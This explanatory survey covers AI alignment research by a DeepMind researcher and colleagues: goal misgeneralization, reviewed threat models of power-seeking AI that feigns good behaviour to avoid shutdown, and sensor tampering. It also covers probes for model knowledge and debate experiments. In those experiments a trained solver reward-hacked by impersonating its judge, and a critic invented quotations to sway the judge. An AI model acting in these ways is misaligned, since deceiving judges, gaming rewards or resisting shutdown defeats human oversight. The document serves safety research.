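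The 2021 CoinRun study, in which an agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, covered only RL. The paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first used the term "objective robustness failure", and a later version adopted the name that Shah's team used. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied training levels, the failure went away. Variety is an imperfect remedy, though, because designers have to guess in advance which features of the world might change.

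The team acknowledges in the paper that it designed many of its examples to fail, so they give little information about how often such failures arise by themselves. On the forum, Maximilian Kaufmann asked whether the results had taken much "coaxing". Shah replied from memory that the sphere case had taken none, and that the Gopher example had worked as soon as somebody thought of it. Others had taken more effort. In a gridworld, the team wanted an agent to learn to collect shields against monsters and to keep collecting them after the monsters were gone. At first it ran away, so they made the monsters faster. They also dropped many ideas that did not work. For example, they had thought that a model which had learned to summarise news might invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was generally odd and did not look like the competent pursuit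 of a wrong goal.

The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the people who rated its answers in training would have preferred a refusal, this was goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, so they may have favoured such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One InstructGPT author guessed that the raters had disagreed.

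Shah and colleagues cared about the distinction because of what it might mean for more capable systems. A deceptively aligned system behaves in training exactly like one that does what its designers intend, so even a perfect reward cannot distinguish the two. In their example, an AI programmer wants people to click "merge" on its code. For a long time the best way to get them to do so is to write good code, but eventually the AI finds that it can steal money and bribe people instead. They called the story "quite implausible" in its details, but knew of no technical reason that ruled out such a catastrophe.

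### Which catastrophe is most likely?

Kenton's clearest public statement on catastrophic risk is a pair of forum posts from November 2022, *Clarifying AI X-risk* and *Threat Model Literature Review*. Kenton is the first author of both, and Shah is the second. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. A threat model is an account of how people come to build a dangerous AI system and how it then leads to catastrophe.

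The team reviewed ten threat models and sorted them by technical cause and path to catastrophe. Eight end with a misaligned system that seeks power. Five of these combine specification gaming with goal misgeneralization, two (by Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger) rely mainly on goal misgeneralization, and one (by Michael Cohen and colleagues) relies on specification gaming. In the remaining two, by Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, many systems come to run more and more of the economy in pursuit of output or other easily measured targets, and people gradually lose their influence over its direction.

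Shah's threat model, which first appeared in the review, is a simple argument for why a system might seek power even if nobody asked it to. Training is a search for programs that do well at difficult tasks, and programs that plan ahead tend to do well. One such program might list every possible plan, predict the results and carry out the plan that scores best on some measure, such as the number of paperclips. It could order a million paperclips with its designers' money, but they would then notice and switch it off. It would score higher by behaving well while it secretly looked for a way to break into other computers and make itself impossible to switch off, and then producing astronomically many paperclips. The same reasoning applies to any measure that differs from what people want and on which a system could score higher with more resources.

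The reviewers found gaps in this argument. The secretive plan is much more complicated than the others, so a real system with limited computing power is less likely to consider it. Shah's model also needs stronger reasons to think that training would produce a planner of this kind. The team also discussed Christiano's separate story about influence-seeking systems and wrote that there was limited evidence of power-seeking in the machine learning systems of 2022. They were also wary of Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he reached by multiplying the probabilities of six claims. Few people are well enough calibrated to put any one claim near 100%, so multiplying several may make the total too low.

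The team then looked for a threat model its members could agree on. They asked what the most likely path to an existential catastrophe would be, assuming misaligned AI caused one, so their answer is not an estimate of how probable a catastrophe is. They expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing models, fine-tuned with human feedback, without many more fundamental breakthroughs. A mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization would then produce a system that seeks power and plans towards a goal nobody intended. Its developers would not catch it in time, because it would behave well as long as that served its purpose. The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, since many of the threat models share this core.

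Cohen objected to how the review treated his paper, which concerns an agent that receives its reward through a sensor. If an agent is rewarded for keeping a room warm, the reward could depend on the room's temperature or on the thermometer's reading. A sufficiently advanced agent would run an experiment to find out which, learn that only the reading counts, and tamper with the thermometer. The review called it a weakness that the argument leaves out supervised learning, in which a system learns to imitate given answers. Cohen replied that this is hardly a weakness if supervised learning is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. He also considered it a strength that the argument does not depend on any particular learning method.

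Kenton answered that the team had judged each threat model by how well it helped them generate and prioritise research projects, and had not meant to give an overall verdict. He added a note saying so at the top of the post. He accepted that the lack of specific assumptions was a strength as well as a weakness, but said it made research projects harder to derive. He also asked whether an agent whose goal had misgeneralized might pursue something other than its reward, and why an agent would need all available energy to protect its computer when a moderate amount might be enough. Cohen replied that his paper already dealt with the point about goals, because it discusses at length how much credence an agent would give to each interpretation of its past rewards. An agent completely sure that the reward was about the room would leave the thermometer alone, but Cohen thought such certainty would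 limit an advanced agent's performance in many situations.

### What networks learn, and what they know

In Soares's threat model, an AI system's capabilities at some point generalise very suddenly. The reviewers doubted this, but mentioned one apparent precedent, "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only after much more training begins to get new ones right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, with Kenton as third author, explained it as a competition between two mechanisms inside the network. The network quickly learns to memorise, while a mechanism that computes the general rule develops slowly but can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, gradually shifts the network towards the general rule. Memorising more examples takes larger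 parameters, but the rule needs the same parameters for any number of examples, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller parameters than the rule. The team tested this mainly on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock. They took networks that had reached 100% accuracy on new sums and trained them further on only part of the data. Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on new sums fell almost to zero, and that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the team had predicted. They also expected that some networks near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both mechanisms. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly did, and one of these levelled off at 83% accuracy. The explanation is incomplete, because grokking also occurs, more slowly, without weight decay. The team suspected that some other feature of training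 then has a similar effect.

If researchers could read off what a model knows, they could catch one that knows its behaviour is unwanted. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which seemed to be a step towards this. The method gives a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activity. The probe assigns probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two answers are true. Training minimises $(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$, which pushes the probabilities to add up to one and the smaller one towards zero, and it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), on which Kenton was an equal first author with Farquhar and Varma, showed that this is not enough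 to single out knowledge. It proved that a probe can minimise the formula by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe scores a perfect zero if it gives "yes" a probability of one and "no" a probability of zero whenever the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse otherwise. In the paper's experiments, probes did learn irrelevant features. When the researchers added one of two random words to each text, a probe could end up detecting the word, and when they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could end up predicting her opinion instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove conspicuous but irrelevant features by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This does not solve the harder problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is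 simulating would believe, which Farquhar and colleagues expected to persist for future unsupervised methods.

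## Supervising stronger AI systems, and Kenton's present role, 2024–2026

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only to the extent that raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If they cannot follow a long proof, a wrong proof that looks right earns as much reward as a correct one, and the model learns to write convincing proofs whether or not they are correct. After the 2023 work on probes, which had failed to isolate what a model knows, Kenton turned to scalable oversight, the study of methods that let people, or weaker models, accurately supervise more capable AI. Google DeepMind now calls this amplified oversight.

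One such method is debate, which Irving proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Because each is trying to win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may not have to check everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

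Irving and two colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of debate, a judge with little computing power can correctly decide problems far harder than it could solve alone. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and they did not show whether debate helps with real models.

### The 2024 experiments

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a NeurIPS paper by Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues, with Kenton and Siegel contributing equally, examines how weaker language models can judge stronger ones. Researchers had mostly tested debate between language models on a single reading task, in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could not. A person supervising a very capable AI will lack information and also be worse at reasoning, so the team added tasks in which the debaters and the judge see the same material.

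They turned nine datasets into questions with two possible answers. Three were reading tasks in which only the debaters saw the source text, though a tool showed the judge whether their quotations were genuine. Five had no source text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. The ninth combined text with images. The team took 128 questions from each dataset and made about 5 million model calls. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in the main experiments. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, the older Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google.

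The judges worked under several procedures:

- In direct answering, the judge answers without help. For the reading tasks, the team tried this both with and without the source text.
- In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time.
- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, normally for three rounds, and the judge then decides.
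- In open consultancy and open debate, the AI argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly. In open debate, an opponent argues for the other one.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image task was statistically significant. The comparison between debate and direct answering without the source text was less favourable:

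| Judge | Reading tasks, text hidden from judge | Tasks with no source text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, there was no significant difference (p = 0.11). On the reading tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

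Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. When there was no hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 slightly or not at all. The one significant gain is weak evidence, because the team made several comparisons and a gap that large would appear in about one in 27 even if debate made no difference.

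The open versions are closer to how developers might use these methods in training. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer in 88% of questions on the reading tasks, 84% on the tasks without a source text and 71% on the image task. A judge that accepted every answer from the consultant would therefore be right 88% of the time on the reading tasks while catching no mistakes. The actual judges in open consultancy accepted the consultant's answer as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate when the AI had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. Overall accuracy was sometimes higher in open consultancy, but catching errors matters more for training, because a judge that approves the AI's mistakes will reinforce them.

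The team also wanted to know whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. They paired five debaters of different strength and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated $E_i$ should beat one rated $E_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_j - E_i)/500}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. Stronger debaters also led to more accurate judgements, but the effect was modest and showed up mainly in the reading tasks.

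### How disappointing were the results?

Julian Michael had earlier hired half of New York University's debate team for an experiment with human debaters, in which debate clearly beat consultancy. In an October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he said that DeepMind had not got positive results on tasks without a hidden text, which he found "a little bit disappointing".

Kenton and colleagues had conceded much of this. They called consultancy a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and wrote that a clear win over direct answering would have been strong evidence for debate. They remained optimistic for two reasons. They had only prompted existing models to debate, whereas the theory is about models trained to debate, and the judges' training had probably prepared them to answer questions rather than assess arguments.

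Their transcripts give the second reason some support. The team examined 12 logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Training might produce better judges, but these cases also show that a sound objection does not help a judge who cannot recognise it. Two other results counted against debate, though the team called both only mildly negative. Judges did no better with three rounds than with one, although the chance to rebut an opponent is supposed to be a main advantage of debate. It also did not help to have the debaters generate four arguments and pick the most persuasive, a rough substitute for training them to win.

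Michael also thought researchers needed to train models with debate, and expected this to take as much investment as companies already put into human feedback. He did not think success would solve alignment. A judge can reward an AI for following an instruction, but debate about whether an answer is true does not ensure that the instruction expresses what the user wants, or that the user is right to want it.

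### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also had a theoretical problem, known as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false. Its opponent may know that a flaw exists but be unable to find it. This problem had arisen on its own in earlier experiments. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had also worked on the 2024 experiments, was first author of the 2025 paper that addresses it. Kenton was not an author of that paper.

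In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The estimator does not have to find which subclaim is false. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the argument is so obscure that the prover can't tell which probability is wrong either, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average with computation comparable to a dishonest prover's. An honest prover can also win if it can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly.

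That condition excludes some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent steps are all true. If each step is 99.99% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but at 99.9% per step it is only about 37% likely. The judge should reject such an argument even if it is sound, because nobody can estimate each step's probability that precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety. An early version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

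### Training models to debate

Researchers reported evidence for and against debate at a workshop in London in March 2026. According to the organisers' summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can reduce reward hacking, the kind of specification gaming that exploits errors in the reward. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge.

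Both things happened in the experiments that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. The experiments tested debate in training, which the 2024 study had not done. Kenton is the first of the paper's four equal contributors, who include Greig.

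The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct, and the judge itself did not learn. The researchers compared three ways of providing the reward:

1. The judge reads the solution and votes eight times. The share of votes in favour is the reward, so six votes out of eight earn 0.75.
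2. Before the judge votes, a critic reads the solution and writes a short objection. The critic is the same model with a different prompt, and it earns whatever the solver does not, here 0.25.
3. A program compares the final answer with the known correct one. This served as an approximate upper limit. In the other two set-ups, the researchers used the known answers only to measure what had happened.

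Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

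$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ac - bd}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+d)(b+c)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 75 answers out of 100 are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 24 of the 25 incorrect ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.08.

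The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate closed $(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6)$, or about 45%, of the gap. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't see the peak and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

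The evidence comes from four training runs with debate, three without, and one with the answer-checking program. The team put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Slower learning could also explain why the judge held up for longer. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver, which could by itself delay reward hacking. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't test this explanation. Slower learning less easily explains the higher peak, or why the solver did not learn to impersonate the judge.

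In further experiments, the researchers weakened the judge's reasoning by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver then exploited the judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, nearly restoring the accuracy reached with the normal judge. In 2024, extra rounds had made no difference. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but the rewards gradually overrode the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with normal instructions. They described this as a mild test, since a misaligned goal acquired in training might be harder to remove than one given in a prompt.

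The critic was less reassuring. Its standard prompt included instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that one was correct. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it regularly invented quotations. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, which made accuracy collapse. The researchers solved this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but such limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In another group's experiment on easier problems, solutions also improved while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

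Kenton and his co-authors had conceded in 2021 that a debater rewarded for being convincing might lie. In a blog post with the same title as the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this is acceptable in a critic. They compare it to a defence attorney, who makes the best case for a client, guilty or not. Developers would discard the critic's words after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so only that answer has to be honest and correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that the critic fell short of the comparison, because it also tried to sway the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

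This defence leaves open whether a model that plays both parts learns dishonesty from one of them. The answer matters because researchers hope to use debate to argue that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument, which a developer might one day use. The argument requires that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the system stays honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The critic's success with invented quotations is evidence against the second requirement, at least when the judge is weak. The solver's improvement is evidence for it, but only in mathematics, where answers are unambiguously right or wrong.

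Brown-Cohen and Kenton nevertheless expect AI judges to become common. Many tasks have no answer key, and a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too many for people to read. They expect companies to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. They also suspect that any fixed judge, however intelligent, has flaws that a model will find if trained against it for long enough. They think debate would mainly help by catching such exploitation early, before a model that gets away with small tricks develops a general tendency to pursue its goals by any means. They do not think debate would work on already misaligned models, because two such models could cooperate to fool the judge.

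### Kenton's present role

Kenton is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he works on amplified oversight. He and Brown-Cohen published the August 2026 post with the company's Amplified Oversight Team. He also spoke at the London workshop in March about the relevance of methods that let human supervision keep pace with more capable AI. The organisers' summary gives no further detail of his talk, and the event was off the record by default, according to their *London Alignment Workshop* page.

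The oversight work belongs to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams had become ASAT by August 2024. Google DeepMind divided it into AGI Alignment, which had a subteam for scalable oversight, and Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. The group grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. Shah now leads it, according to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026).

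Kenton was also a core contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend it as the best account of the team's overall plan. They write that amplified oversight is meant to let weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Most of the effort was going into debate experiments, which were still unpublished when they wrote. The August paper appeared a few weeks later.

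Kenton's 2024 and 2026 experiments both used language models in place of human judges, but the team has also studied people. Seeing evidence that an AI had collected greatly helped human raters check facts in AI outputs. But when raters also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much and become less accurate. Another approach, called MONA, removes the incentive for multi-step tricks rather than trying to improve the judge. It rewards each step according to whether an overseer approves of it in advance, not according to how things turn out.

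Farquhar and Shah expect ASAT to spend a growing share of its effort applying its research, mainly by aligning current Gemini models and monitoring AI agents, but they plan to keep investing in amplified oversight. Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend to extend debate to tasks without clear right answers, where a more powerful model could take the place of an answer key. They also intend to find ways other than word limits to stop the critic from manipulating the judge.
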